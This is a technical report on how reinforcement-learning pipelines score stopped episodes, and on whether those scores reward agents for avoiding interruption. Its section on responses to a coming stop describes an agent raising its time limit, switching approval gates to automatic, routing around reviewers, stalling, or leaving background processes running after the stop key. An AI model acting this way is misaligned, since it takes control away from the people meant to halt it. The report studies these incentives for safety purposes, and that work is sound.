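# Time limits, interruptions and approval checks in agent training: do they reward avoiding being stopped?

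## How a training episode ends, and who ends it

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm makes the behaviour behind good scores more likely. Developers use it to train AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a code editor. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first input until the attempt receives its score. Many episodes end because the agent hands in its work. Others end because time runs out, the text grows too long, a server crashes, a person interrupts, or a reviewer refuses permission for an action. In this report, a stop is any end or pause that the agent did not choose.

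Stops matter for AI safety because people need to be able to halt an agent that is doing something wrong, and training could unintentionally reward behaviour that makes halting less likely. Older theoretical work on this problem covers safe interruptibility, the property that an agent interrupted during learning still learns to act as if it would not be interrupted again. But most stops in today's agent training come from timers and counters that nobody added for safety.

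### From a task to a training update

A language-model agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and writes text, which may include reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to run a test file. A program executes the call and adds the output to what the model reads next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the length of one attempt at a task as 10 to 100 steps.

When an episode ends, the agent receives an outcome reward, a single score for the result, not the steps. In coding tasks the score is typically 1 if the submitted change passes a set of tests and 0 if it does not. This score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is coarse. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent building a predictive model, where a program that cannot load its data and one that is nearly correct can both be scored as failures.

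A score of 1 or 0 means little until there is something to compare it with. The comparison value is the baseline, and a common way to get one is to let the agent try the same task several times and take the mean score of the group. The usual name for this method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *ECHO* (2026) writes the resulting credit, which the field calls the advantage, as

A = (r − r̄) / (s + ε)

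where r is the reward of one attempt, r̄ the mean of the group, s the group's standard deviation and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix one bug. The first submits a patch that passes the tests. The second and third submit patches that fail. The fourth is still running its tests when its half-hour limit expires, and the pipeline scores the unfinished work as a failure. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. The policy gradient update then makes the text the model wrote in the first attempt more likely and the text it wrote in the other three less likely. The unfinished patch may have been correct, but it gets the same advantage as the two wrong ones.

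This update assigns credit to the whole attempt, so a wise decision at step 3 and a pointless one at step 40 get the same push. The trainer applies the push only to the model's own output and excludes tool outputs, since the model did not write them. If all four attempts had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero. The training recipe in *AgentMath* (2025) drops such problems from the batch.

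Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the settings of a real pipeline of this kind in unusual detail in *FC-SWE*. They trained a small language model to repair software, with 16 tasks per update and eight first attempts at each task. Their baseline for an attempt is the mean of the other attempts in its group, a small variation on the formula above. The one exception to whole-attempt credit is that a message containing an invalid tool call or malformed reasoning gets a fixed advantage of −5, whatever the tests show. Each attempt can use up to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), 100 exchanges between model and tools, and 1,800 seconds.

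Late in the ordinary GRPO run, 10.5% of attempts filled the token budget, or about 13 of the 128 attempts in an update. In a second run, where the agent got another try after each failure, the figure was 5.2%. Neither figure includes attempts that hit the limit of 100 exchanges or separates out other causes such as the timer, so the full share of stopped attempts could be higher.

### The ways an episode can end

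| Ending | Who or what causes it | Can the agent foresee it? | Can the agent affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submits | The agent | Yes | Entirely. This is a choice, so it is not a stop |
| Time limit | A timer that the developers set | Only if the prompt or a tool shows the time | Yes, through the number and length of its actions; slow servers play a part too |
| Step or tool-call cap | A counter in the training program | Yes, if the prompt states the cap | Almost entirely |
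| Token or context limit | A set budget, or the longest text that the model can take in | Roughly; an exact count is seldom in view | Yes, through what it writes and how much output its commands return |
| Crash | A faulty tool or server, sometimes the agent's own command | Rarely | Sometimes, for instance by not exhausting the memory |
| Interruption by a person | A user or supervisor | Sometimes, from the person's earlier messages | Yes, through what it does and what it lets the person see |
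| Refused or unanswered approval | The person or checking program at the approval gate | The gate, often; the answer, less so | Yes: whether to ask, when, and in what words |

An approval gate, in the last row, is a point where the agent must wait until a person or a checking program allows an action.

An agent has a good deal of influence over when it reaches a time limit, even though the limit seems the clearest case of an outside event. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* notes that actions may take different amounts of time to execute, so an agent that decides to train a large model uses more of its time than one that decides to train a small one. Agents also influence when they reach length limits. In *AgentMath*, an attempt ends early when its content passes 32,000 tokens or its tool calls pass a maximum, and both counts depend on what the agent does.

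For training, the last column of the table matters more than the one before it. A policy-gradient update does not require foresight from the agent. If attempts with short commands time out less often, and timeouts score badly, short commands become more frequent even when the agent's input never includes a clock. An agent that knows about a limit can also plan around that specific limit in a new situation.

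The "who" column doesn't show which stops reflect a judgement about the agent's work. A timer cuts off good and bad work alike, but a person usually interrupts because of what the agent is doing, and a reviewer refuses a particular action. These interruptions and refusals matter most to a safety argument, yet the standard training tools seem to leave them out.

rLLM, an open library for training language-model agents, has seven labels for why an attempt ended: the task is done, too many turns, a timeout, an overlong prompt, an overlong response, an error, and unknown. There is no label for a human interruption or a refused approval. Prime Intellect's *Environments*, the guide to a version of its training library that the company has since deprecated, lists built-in stops for errors, prompt length, turns and total tokens, with a wall-clock timeout as a separate option. Here too, no person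 appears. Developers can write stop conditions of their own in that library, so nothing prevents them from simulating an interruption; the defaults just do not include one. Two open libraries are thin evidence about what the large laboratories do inside their own systems, which may well differ.

Software for running agents differs from software for training them. One agent loop documented on Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for software packages, has separate end reasons for a manual stop, an interrupt signal from the keyboard or system, and a cancellation after a human rejection or a timeout. People do use such controls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents, including its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users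 approved fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupted more often, typically when something seemed unusual. A real person may therefore interrupt an agent for the first time only after its training has ended.

Even among mechanical stops, what happens next can depend on the cause. rLLM's *Workflow* code catches timeouts and crashes, gathers the steps the agent had completed, computes a reward from them and attaches the label. The library's *workflow engine* retries an attempt after a timeout, an error or a length overrun, up to a set number of tries, but does not retry one that used up its turns. Of two attempts equally close to a solution, one may therefore be retried and the other not, depending on which limit each reached first.

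### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning had terms for the ways an episode can end well before language-model agents. The reference definitions come from Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym and a standard interface between learning algorithms and the tasks they train on. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of Gymnasium's documentation, defines termination as the end of an episode after "reaching a terminal state that is defined as part of the environment definition", such as success at the task or a robot falling over. Truncation is the end of an episode after "an externally defined condition", meaning one outside the Markov decision process, which is the formal description of the task's states, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards.

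*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines truncation more narrowly than the documentation does. In the paper, termination depends on the state reached and truncation depends on time. The documentation's wider wording suits agents better, because a person can interrupt an episode that could have continued, whatever the step count.

The difference has a mathematical consequence. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the reward that the agent can expect from there onwards. After termination nothing more can come, so that value is zero. After truncation the agent could have gone on collecting reward, and the algorithm should fill in an estimate of what it would have collected, its continuation value. The name for this filling-in is bootstrapping. In the documentation's notation the learning target for a step is

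target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(next state)

where γ discounts later rewards, V is the estimated value, and "terminated" is 1 after a termination and 0 otherwise, including after a truncation.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the effect with a racing car that must complete a fixed number of laps. If the episode terminates after the last lap, the best policy may cross the line so fast that the car would hit the wall a second later, since the episode ends before the crash. If the episode is truncated instead, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, which makes it somewhat slower over the counted laps but safer at the end of them.

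Programmers long failed to distinguish episodes that end naturally from those that are cut short, partly because early versions of Gym returned a single "done" signal for both. In *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the Farama Foundation reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a widely taught learning algorithm) handled the distinction correctly in July 2022. Gym has returned two separate signals since version 0.26, and this is now ordinary practice. For example, *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library for fast credit calculations, keeps separate flags for an episode that ended naturally and one that was cut short but "continues in principle".

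Of the endings in the table, submission is termination, while crashes and human interruptions are truncation under the wider definition. Reaching a time limit can be either. If the limit is part of the task, the Farama Foundation counts reaching it as termination, and the agent's observations must include the remaining time. If the limit is only a practical convenience that the agent cannot observe, reaching it is truncation. A half-hour timer can therefore change from truncation to termination when a developer rewrites the task to include a deadline and a visible clock.

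Approval gates are harder to classify. After a refusal, the agent may try another way, so the episode has only paused. If nobody answers a request, the agent may wait until the timer ends the episode, and the log then shows a timeout although the real cause was an absent reviewer.

GRPO has no value estimate to replace the missing part of a truncated episode. It has only the score and the group mean, so unless the developers add something, the update does not distinguish termination from truncation.

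### Four responses to a coming stop

An agent can make itself less likely to be stopped in several ways, only some of which are worrying. Suppose an agent has half an hour to fix a bug in an online shop that shows some customers delivery dates a day too early. The full test suite takes twelve minutes. Any change to the database structure needs a person's approval. The developer who set the task is watching and can type a message or press a stop key.

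The agent can finish sooner by running only the handful of tests that concern dates and submitting after eighteen minutes. This is usually what the developers want from a time limit. If the agent submits without running any tests, its work is careless, but the timer and the stop key would still have worked.

An agent can avoid an approval check by choosing a route that does not trigger it. For example, suppose an agent needs approval to add a time-zone column to the orders table, but not to correct the code that displays the date. If the fault is in the display code, correcting that code is better engineering and saves the reviewer some time. If the stored dates are wrong, the same edit hides the problem and bypasses the reviewer who might have noticed it. An observer would need to know the code, and perhaps the agent's reasons, to tell which of these happened.

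The agent can delay the stop. Suppose a developer tells it that it is working on the wrong copy of the code and should stop. The agent starts the twelve-minute test suite before it replies, or it promises to stop after one more edit and makes three. Taking a second to finish writing a file so that it isn't corrupted is harmless, but twelve more minutes of work on the wrong code is not, and in a more dangerous task the agent may stop too late to prevent the harm.

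The agent can also disable the stop or work around it. For example, it can raise the time limit in a settings file, switch the approval gate to automatic, or make the database change through a script that the gate does not check. It can also start a background process that keeps running after someone presses the stop key. Delaying and disabling the stop are the safety concern because both take control away from the person who is supposed to have it. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, an agent that finished in eighteen minutes and one that raised the limit and finished in forty both receive a 1.

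## What the reward credits when a stop counts as failure

When a stop cuts an episode short, the training pipeline must choose a score for the episode or leave it out of the update. This choice determines how much credit an agent gets for making stops less likely, whether by finishing sooner or by raising the time limit in a settings file. The derivations and numerical example below are original to this report, though *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already derived part of the result for limits on answer length.

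### The credit for avoiding a stop

Consider a moment in an episode at which a stop may come. Call the chance of the stop p and the score that the pipeline enters for a stopped episode c. If no stop comes, the agent carries on and can expect a reward of v, its continuation value. When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, v is the agent's chance of success from that moment on. The expected score is

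(1 − p) × v + p × c = v − p × (v − c)

Now let the agent behave in a way that lowers the chance of a stop from p to p′ and changes nothing else. Its expected score rises by

(p − p′) × (v − c)

The factor v − c is the avoidance incentive. When it is positive, training reinforces behavior that makes stops rarer, and when it is negative, training reinforces behavior that causes them. When it is zero, the agent has no incentive either way.

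Avoiding a stop usually has a downside too, because the agent spends steps on it or risks damaging its own work. If this lowers the expected score by k, avoidance raises the expected score overall only when (p − p′) × (v − c) is larger than k.

The continuation value, v, is an amount of reward, which can differ from what the developers want. Suppose a person stops an agent because it is about to delete customer records. If the tests don't cover those records, the agent may still have an 80% chance of passing the tests, in which case v is still 0.8. A good reason for a stop reduces the incentive to avoid it only if the scoring program would also have detected the fault.

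### One example under five scoring rules

The agent that has to fix the delivery dates in the online shop could follow either of two policies, or ways of choosing its actions. Under policy W, it works on the bug directly. A stop ends 30% of these attempts, and 80% of the rest succeed. Under policy D, it first disables the stop, for instance by editing the settings file, and then works on the bug. It is never stopped, but the extra step takes effort and sometimes breaks something, so 75% of the attempts succeed. The example assumes that the stopped W attempts would also have succeeded 80% of the time.

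| Score for a stopped episode (c) | Credit per stop avoided (v − c) | Mean score of W | Mean score of D | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 0.26 | 0.75 | D |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.75 | D |
| 0.5 (partial credit) | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.75 | D |
| 0.8 (continuation value) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | W |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | W |

With c = 0, a stopped episode counts as an ordinary failure. W is the better way to fix bugs, but it scores 0.56 and D scores 0.75. In a large group with equal numbers of both, the mean is 0.655, so before any division by the standard deviation, a W attempt has an average advantage of about −0.1 and a D attempt one of about +0.1. The update credits everything D attempts have in common, including the edit to the settings file, even if nobody rewards that edit specifically.

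A penalty of c = −1 widens D's lead to 0.49, more than twice its lead at c = 0. *DAPO* (2025) describes a punitive reward for truncated answers as its default setting, and also raises the objection that sound reasoning can lose points only for being long.

Partial credit for the work done shrinks the incentive to avoid being stopped, but rarely to zero. W overtakes D only once c passes about 0.63, where the credit for removing the stop no longer makes up for what the agent loses by removing it. Actual partial scores can be well below that, because they measure only what the agent has done so far. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents on scientific software, scores a repair by how much of the gap it closes between the broken program and a correct one. If the broken program gets 60% agreement with the reference results and a half-finished repair gets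 70%, the score is 0.25. An agent with that score may still have had an 80% chance of finishing the repair, and v depends on what it could still have done.

A reward can also favor being stopped over finishing. Suppose a pipeline gives partial credit to stopped episodes but scores finished ones only 1 or 0. An agent that passes nine of ten tests and doesn't know how to fix the tenth would score 0.9 if it were stopped now and 0 if it submitted, so it would do better by waiting for the time limit.

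If the pipeline enters the continuation value v itself, W leads by 0.05, the amount of reward D loses by taking its detour. Removing the stop carries no penalty under this rule, so if the detour took away no reward, both policies would score 0.80 and the update would favour neither. The rule also requires somebody to know v or estimate it well, and bootstrapping is an attempt to estimate it.

At c = 1 the incentive changes sign, and W now gains from its stops. A third policy, which provokes a stop at the first step, does better than either of the others. It scores 1.00 on every attempt without fixing anything.

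A score of 0 is correct when the stopped episode had no chance of success. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) discusses ESPO, a method that ends some attempts early and counts them as failures. ESPO's developers reported a 2.7% rate of stopping attempts that would have succeeded. If that is a share of the stopped attempts, v was about 0.03 and there was almost nothing to gain from avoiding the cut-off. A slow but competent agent on a half-hour timer could gain much more, because it may have succeeded with more time.

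### Two experiments with stops scored at zero

He and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a limit of 8K tokens per answer and gave truncated answers a 0. They write the mean score as a product,

mean score = u × g

where u is the share of answers that finish within the limit and g the accuracy among those. (The letters are chosen here.) Training can therefore raise the score by getting more answers right or by getting more of them finished. At the start the limit cut off about 40% of the answers. Over roughly the first 100 training steps the overall accuracy rose although the accuracy of the finished answers fell sharply. The early gain came from fewer truncations. Only afterwards did the finished answers begin to improve.

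In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) isolated the effect of losing future reward. They used a simulated moon lander with an emergency stop that an expert triggers when the lander behaves badly. They started from an existing policy and set the reward for interventions to zero throughout, so the policy should have stayed the same. But they recorded each emergency stop as a termination, and the lander learned to avoid interventions while its success rate collapsed.

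Pronovost and colleagues attribute this to the rewards the policy loses when the episode ends. In their algorithm these include rewards for staying close to the original policy, so v was above zero while c was zero. Their own method therefore records the stop as a truncation, so that bootstrapping restores the missing value. The experiment is good evidence that training can reward avoiding a stop even when the stop carries no penalty. However, it does not involve a language model, and its algorithm, unlike GRPO, learns state values.

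### Leaving stopped episodes out

Whether discarding stopped episodes avoids the problem depends on the baseline, even though a discarded episode adds no reward or penalty of its own to the update. Suppose first that the pipeline compares each kept episode's reward with the mean reward of the kept episodes and does not divide by the standard deviation.

A policy-gradient update weights each episode's contribution by its advantage. By a standard identity, if the weight is a score, the average weighted contribution over many episodes is the gradient of the mean score, the direction in which small changes to the model raise that mean fastest. Below, ∇ is the gradient, u is the share of episodes not ended by a stop, and g is the success rate among those episodes.

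1. Each kept episode has the multiplier "reward minus g", and each discarded one has the multiplier 0.
2. The reward part averages to the gradient of u × g, because only kept successes count towards it.
3. The baseline part averages to g × ∇u, because every kept episode contributes the same amount g.
4. The expected update is therefore ∇(u × g) − g × ∇u. By the product rule the first term equals u × ∇g + g × ∇u, and the second cancels half of it.

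What remains is

expected update = u × ∇g

With c = 0 and no discarding, the update would be u × ∇g + g × ∇u. The second term is the credit for making stops rarer, and discarding with this baseline removes it.

In the example, with an equal mix of W and D, the success rate among kept attempts is about 0.77. Kept W attempts average 0.03 above that, and 70% of W attempts are kept, so the average advantage per W attempt is about +0.02. For D it is about −0.02. The update now favours W, the policy that leaves the stop alone.

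The same result follows from the first formula. A discarded episode has an advantage of zero, as if it had scored the baseline, so c is in effect equal to g and the avoidance incentive is v − g. If stops happen regardless of how well an episode is going, the stopped episodes had average prospects, so v equals g and the agent gains nothing by avoiding stops. But if an episode is going badly, v is below g, and the agent gains from a stop.

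For example, suppose that in 100 attempts under W, stops end 30, and of the other 70, 56 succeed and 14 fail. A stalling policy works the same way, except that in half of the failing cases it starts one long job after another until the timer runs out. That leaves 63 kept attempts, 56 of them successes, so its kept success rate is 89% instead of 80%, even though it fixes no additional bugs. In an equal mix of the two policies, the stalling policy has an average advantage of about +0.03 and W has one of about −0.03. Under c = 0, they would have tied at 0.56.

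All this takes is that hard cases lead to longer work and that the longest work drops out of the statistics.

He et al. ran an experiment that closely matches this derivation. They trained a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family with 16 answers per problem, masked the truncated answers and computed the baseline from the rest. The accuracy of the finished answers rose, as expected, but the share of truncated answers also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. They called this "a form of reward hacking". When they tested the model with a limit of 32K tokens, enough for almost any answer to finish, accuracy had not improved over the course of training.

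Some of this growth may occur because longer reasoning is often more accurate. Once nothing counts against length, answers may grow towards the limit even if training does not select for failing ones, and the overall result would look similar. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports the same drift in coding models. The larger the share of truncated answers the trainers masked, the faster outputs grew and the closer they settled to the maximum. Masking all truncated answers brought quick early gains and then a rapid decline, while masking only some was more stable. Neither experiment shows how much of the growth came from hiding failures.

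The run by He and colleagues also divided by the standard deviation, a step the derivation leaves out. In a large group, this changes the size of a task's update but not its direction. In a small group, the standard deviation varies with the particular outcomes, so the result is only approximate. *DLER* (2025) measured the variance of the advantages for one model as 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.4 with a limit of 4,000. It attributes GRPO's more biased estimates under tight limits to this higher variance.

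#### Discarded from the update but counted in the baseline

Some pipelines mask the stopped episode and still include its score in the group mean. If that score is 0, the baseline falls from g to u × g, and the same steps as before give

expected update = u × ∇g + (1 − u) × g × ∇u

When stopped episodes score zero, they lower the mean reward, so a finished episode scores above average partly because it finished. This restores part of the credit for avoiding a stop, in proportion to the share of episodes that are stopped.

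W and D are almost equal here, at about +0.10 and +0.095 in an equal mix. The update favours D when nearly all attempts follow W, which makes the baseline low, and favours W when nearly all follow D. With only these two policies available, training would settle at around 61% W and 39% D, and the D attempts would still remove the stop.

He and colleagues also tried this variant, and its results fell between those of full masking and no masking. Geng and colleagues used it, without dividing by the standard deviation, to train a small model on two collections of scientific repair tasks. Between the first and last five recorded steps, the share of attempts that ran out of budget fell from 39.5% to 6.6% in one collection and from 34.1% to 23.8% in the other. He and colleagues saw the opposite with the kept-only baseline, a difference the formula predicts. These results only weakly confirm the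 formula, because the agents also became much better at the tasks, and better agents tend to finish sooner.

They also report a run without the mask, in which mean reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573 and then fell to 0.078, while the text per turn shrank from 1,125 tokens to 327. Full credit for avoiding the limit may have encouraged the shorter turns, but one run is not enough to establish that.

Whichever baseline the developers choose, the factor u in front of ∇g means that little of the batch is left to learn from when stops are common. The practitioners' report *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many sound attempts hit the length limit. Masking them left too few attempts per group for their scores to differ, so the advantages vanished and the reward stopped rising, without any error message. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

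### When the credit changes behaviour

A positive avoidance incentive can produce an agent that disables its timer only if the agent can affect the stop. If a server crashes at random, nothing the agent does changes p, so the score for crashed episodes adds noise to training without favouring any behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) formally models cases where an outside observer may end the episode because of what the agent has done so far, such as a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable. Its algorithm estimates the chance of such an ending and takes it into account when choosing actions. Avoiding the stop is desirable in this example because the car does it by driving more smoothly.

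Training must also sample the behaviour, because a policy gradient can only reinforce what the agent has tried. If an agent edits the settings file in one attempt out of 10,000, a pipeline like that of Liufu and colleagues, with 128 first attempts per update, would sample the edit about once every 78 updates. Each edit would be worth +0.19 on average among W attempts at c = 0, but such a rare signal can easily be lost in the noise from other attempts.

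*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated agent that can disable the button a person uses to take control of it. When nobody pressed the button during training, the agent went straight to its goal and earned a total reward of 9,967. A person then pressed the button 50 times, and the agent's reward fell to 5,655. It still never disabled the button, because doing so took extra steps and had never earned it any reward. Language models may behave differently, because they have read a great deal about timers, settings files and background processes before reinforcement learning begins and may try manipulating them without having learned to do so from reward.

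Finally, there must be no easier legitimate response that earns the same credit. The example could include a quick policy that skips needless test runs, so that a stop ends only 5% of its attempts, and 80% of the rest succeed. At c = 0 this policy would score 0.76, a little above D. Some developers rely on this effect. *DLER* deliberately uses truncation as the simplest way to penalise length. When He and colleagues scored truncated answers 0 in training, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. They judged this a benefit and left masking out of their final recipe.

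But early in training, the update reinforces D as well as the quick policy. While almost every attempt follows W, the group mean is near 0.56, and both policies score about 0.2 above it. D falls below the mean only once the quick policy has become common, and by then the agent may have practiced removing stops over many updates. A model that can only write a shorter answer can't remove stops, which limits how far the results on mathematics apply to agents with a terminal.

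### How the sign of the rewards can reverse the incentive

When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, a stop that scores 0 can never be better than continuing, because the continuation value v cannot fall below 0. With rewards and penalties at every step, v is the sum of those still to come, which can be negative. A stop usually replaces that sum with 0, so it can be better than continuing.

Suppose the developers subtract 0.01 from the shop agent's reward for each step to discourage dawdling. With an 80% chance of success and 40 steps of work ahead, v is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the agent still gains by avoiding a stop. With 100 steps ahead, v is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so under the same rule the agent gains by being stopped.

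*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. It shows that the agent behaves as though death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though nobody specified that reward. If the agent knows its environment, rewards are never negative and something better than 0 is available, it avoids actions that lead to certain death. But if it knows its environment and all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists.

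Adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choices here, though it normally wouldn't, because death keeps its implicit reward of 0 while the other rewards shift. If the range moves from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, death goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire that would lead a dangerously capable agent to end itself, but add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk. They also warn that agents people can build may behave differently from these idealised ones.

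In the shop example, the reversal could easily happen by accident. Suppose a team scores success as 0 and failure as −1, which looks like a harmless change of scale, and the software records 0 for a stopped episode because no score arrived. W now averages −0.14 and D −0.25. These are the values in the c = 1 row of the table minus 1, and the agent that provokes a stop at once gets the top score. If success is +1 and failure −1, a recorded 0 is equivalent to c = 0.5, and the update favours D again. A score for stops therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scores for success and failure.

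In imitation learning, an agent can sometimes collect more reward by delaying the end of an episode. A second network, the discriminator, rewards the agent for acting like an expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual methods implicitly assign a reward of 0 to the absorbing state, the state in which an episode stays after it has ended. One common reward formula is always positive, so every further step before the end adds reward. In their three-state example, the expert walks straight to the goal. With the values they give, an agent that turns back once before going to the goal collects about 37% more reward than the expert.

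Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the positive formula on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose usual reward includes a bonus for staying upright. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave the same output for every action. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's reward, because a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to prolong the episode. On robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. When a formula gives negative rewards, agents instead end the episode early to avoid further penalties. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected both problems by also learning a reward for the absorbing state.

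*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two faults survival bias and termination bias. It notes that the correction runs into difficulty when a task has several endings, because a single learned reward for "the episode is over" does not distinguish endings that complete the task from those that don't. For a language-model agent, submitting good work and running out of time would need separate values.

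Developers can also continue the penalties after a stop, so that an agent cannot avoid them by being stopped. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small warehouse in which the agent gains 50 points at the goal and loses 1 point per step. It must cross a tile that interrupts it half of the time, and an interrupted agent stays there and keeps losing points until the episode ends at step 100. Pressing a button elsewhere disables the interruption but makes the route longer. If the direct route took ten steps and the button added ten more, the agent would average −30 points by ignoring the button and score +30 by pressing it. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to disable the interruption. But because the penalties continue after an interruption, an agent that cannot reach the goal gains nothing by stepping on the tile.

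## Time limits and context limits

A time limit can be part of the task or only a practical convenience of training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) explains how a learning algorithm should treat each kind. Its experiments used small simulated worlds and robots, years before developers trained language models on long tasks, but the same choice arises in any training pipeline that cuts attempts off.

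### When the limit belongs to the task

Pardo and colleagues' smallest example shows why the agent must then see the clock. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can wait and score 0 or jump to a second state and gain 1 point. The second state has no exit, and the agent loses 1 point for each step it spends there. The best plan is to wait and then jump on the last step. An agent that sees the clock can learn this, but one without a clock cannot tell the last step from the first, so the best it can do is never jump.

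In another example, an agent takes more risks as time runs out. A car sits behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and earns 1 point if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. The agent that could see the time left learned to choose between the two based on that and the remaining distance. Agents without this information learned fixed habits that differed between training runs.

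A short calculation shows why the best choice depends on the time left. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and an overtaking attempt that neither succeeds nor ends in a crash leaves it in place. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps left, an agent that waits first and overtakes only if it is still stuck succeeds 90% of the time, while an agent that overtakes at once, and again if necessary, succeeds 88% of the time. The best policy is to wait with two steps left and overtake with one, so the reward can favour taking risks near a deadline.

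Pardo and colleagues also tested 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. They used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that also learns state values, and ran it from ten random seeds with and without the remaining time as an extra input. Adding the remaining time improved performance on several tasks. It helped most when later rewards counted as much as early ones, a setting in which the agent without it often became unstable. When Hopper, the one-legged robot, had a limit of 300 steps, the agent given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained a little distance, and the episode ended before the resulting fall could reduce its reward.

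### When the limit is only a convenience

A robot that is meant to keep hopping is not useful if it dives at step 300. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues keep the short episodes but bootstrap at the cut-off. This brings the score close to the continuation value, which removes the incentive to avoid being stopped.

They compared the treatments in a small grid where one corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20. Each move loses 1 point, standing still loses nothing, and every episode ends within three steps. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time to reach it and otherwise stood still. The agent with bootstrapping always headed for the 50 points, which is best when there is no time limit. A third agent, with neither a clock nor bootstrapping, behaved wrongly for the task both with and without a limit, because it always walked towards the nearest goal, even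 when it had no chance of arriving.

The third agent went wrong because the same move from the same cell sometimes ended the episode and sometimes didn't, so it learned an average of the two cases. According to Pardo and colleagues' formula, it assigns a value of at least 12 to a cell four moves from the 50-point corner, even though it can't reach the corner from there in three steps.

GRPO avoids this mistake. Pardo and colleagues note that methods that learn only from complete returns, without estimating the value of later states, do not credit a state with the value of goals that are out of reach. But if the agent cannot observe how much time is left, these methods cannot teach it to adjust its behavior to the remaining time either.

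Bootstrapping led to large gains on tasks meant to continue indefinitely. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. The agents with bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard agents, including those trained on episodes of 1,000 steps. In one case, a robot trained on episodes of 200 steps hopped for at least a million steps, or two simulated hours. Agents with bootstrapping also did much better on a task in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, with 50 steps per episode in training and 1,000 in testing.

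Pardo and colleagues also tested experience replay, in which an algorithm learns repeatedly from stored past steps. Earlier researchers had found that a larger store made learning much worse in a grid with a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this over 30 seeds, but when they added bootstrapping at the cut-off, the size of the store hardly mattered. They explain that timeouts happen in different places as the agent's behaviour changes, so old records of timeouts become misleading.

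Pardo and colleagues' method applies to any early ending that is not part of the environment, which would include an interruption by a person. But it depends on reliable estimates, and short episodes may never reach the states that the agent needs to learn about. They suggest varying the starting states as a remedy. This is harder for a language model repairing software, because a starting state halfway through the repair would include edited files and a long record of earlier commands.

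### Which kind of limit an agent faces

Developers of language-model agents seldom say which kind of limit they have in mind, but their test settings can suggest which. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to repair software with at most 100 turns (exchanges between the model and its tools) and 131,072 tokens per attempt. They allowed 150 turns and 262,144 tokens when testing on the harder of their two benchmarks. The training limit was evidently a convenience, since the same agent later had more room, but during training they scored reaching it as the end of the task.

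The context window, the longest text a model can take in, is closer to a real feature of the task because it also limits the agent after training, when people use it, unless the surrounding software summarises older steps. Time limits are somewhere in between, because some users have deadlines and others leave an agent to run overnight.

An attempt can also have some limits that the agent can see and others that it can't. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent with limits of 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 5,400 seconds. After every turn, the agent received a message with the number of turns left. The message included nothing about tokens or seconds, so the agent could plan around the turn limit much more easily than around the other two.

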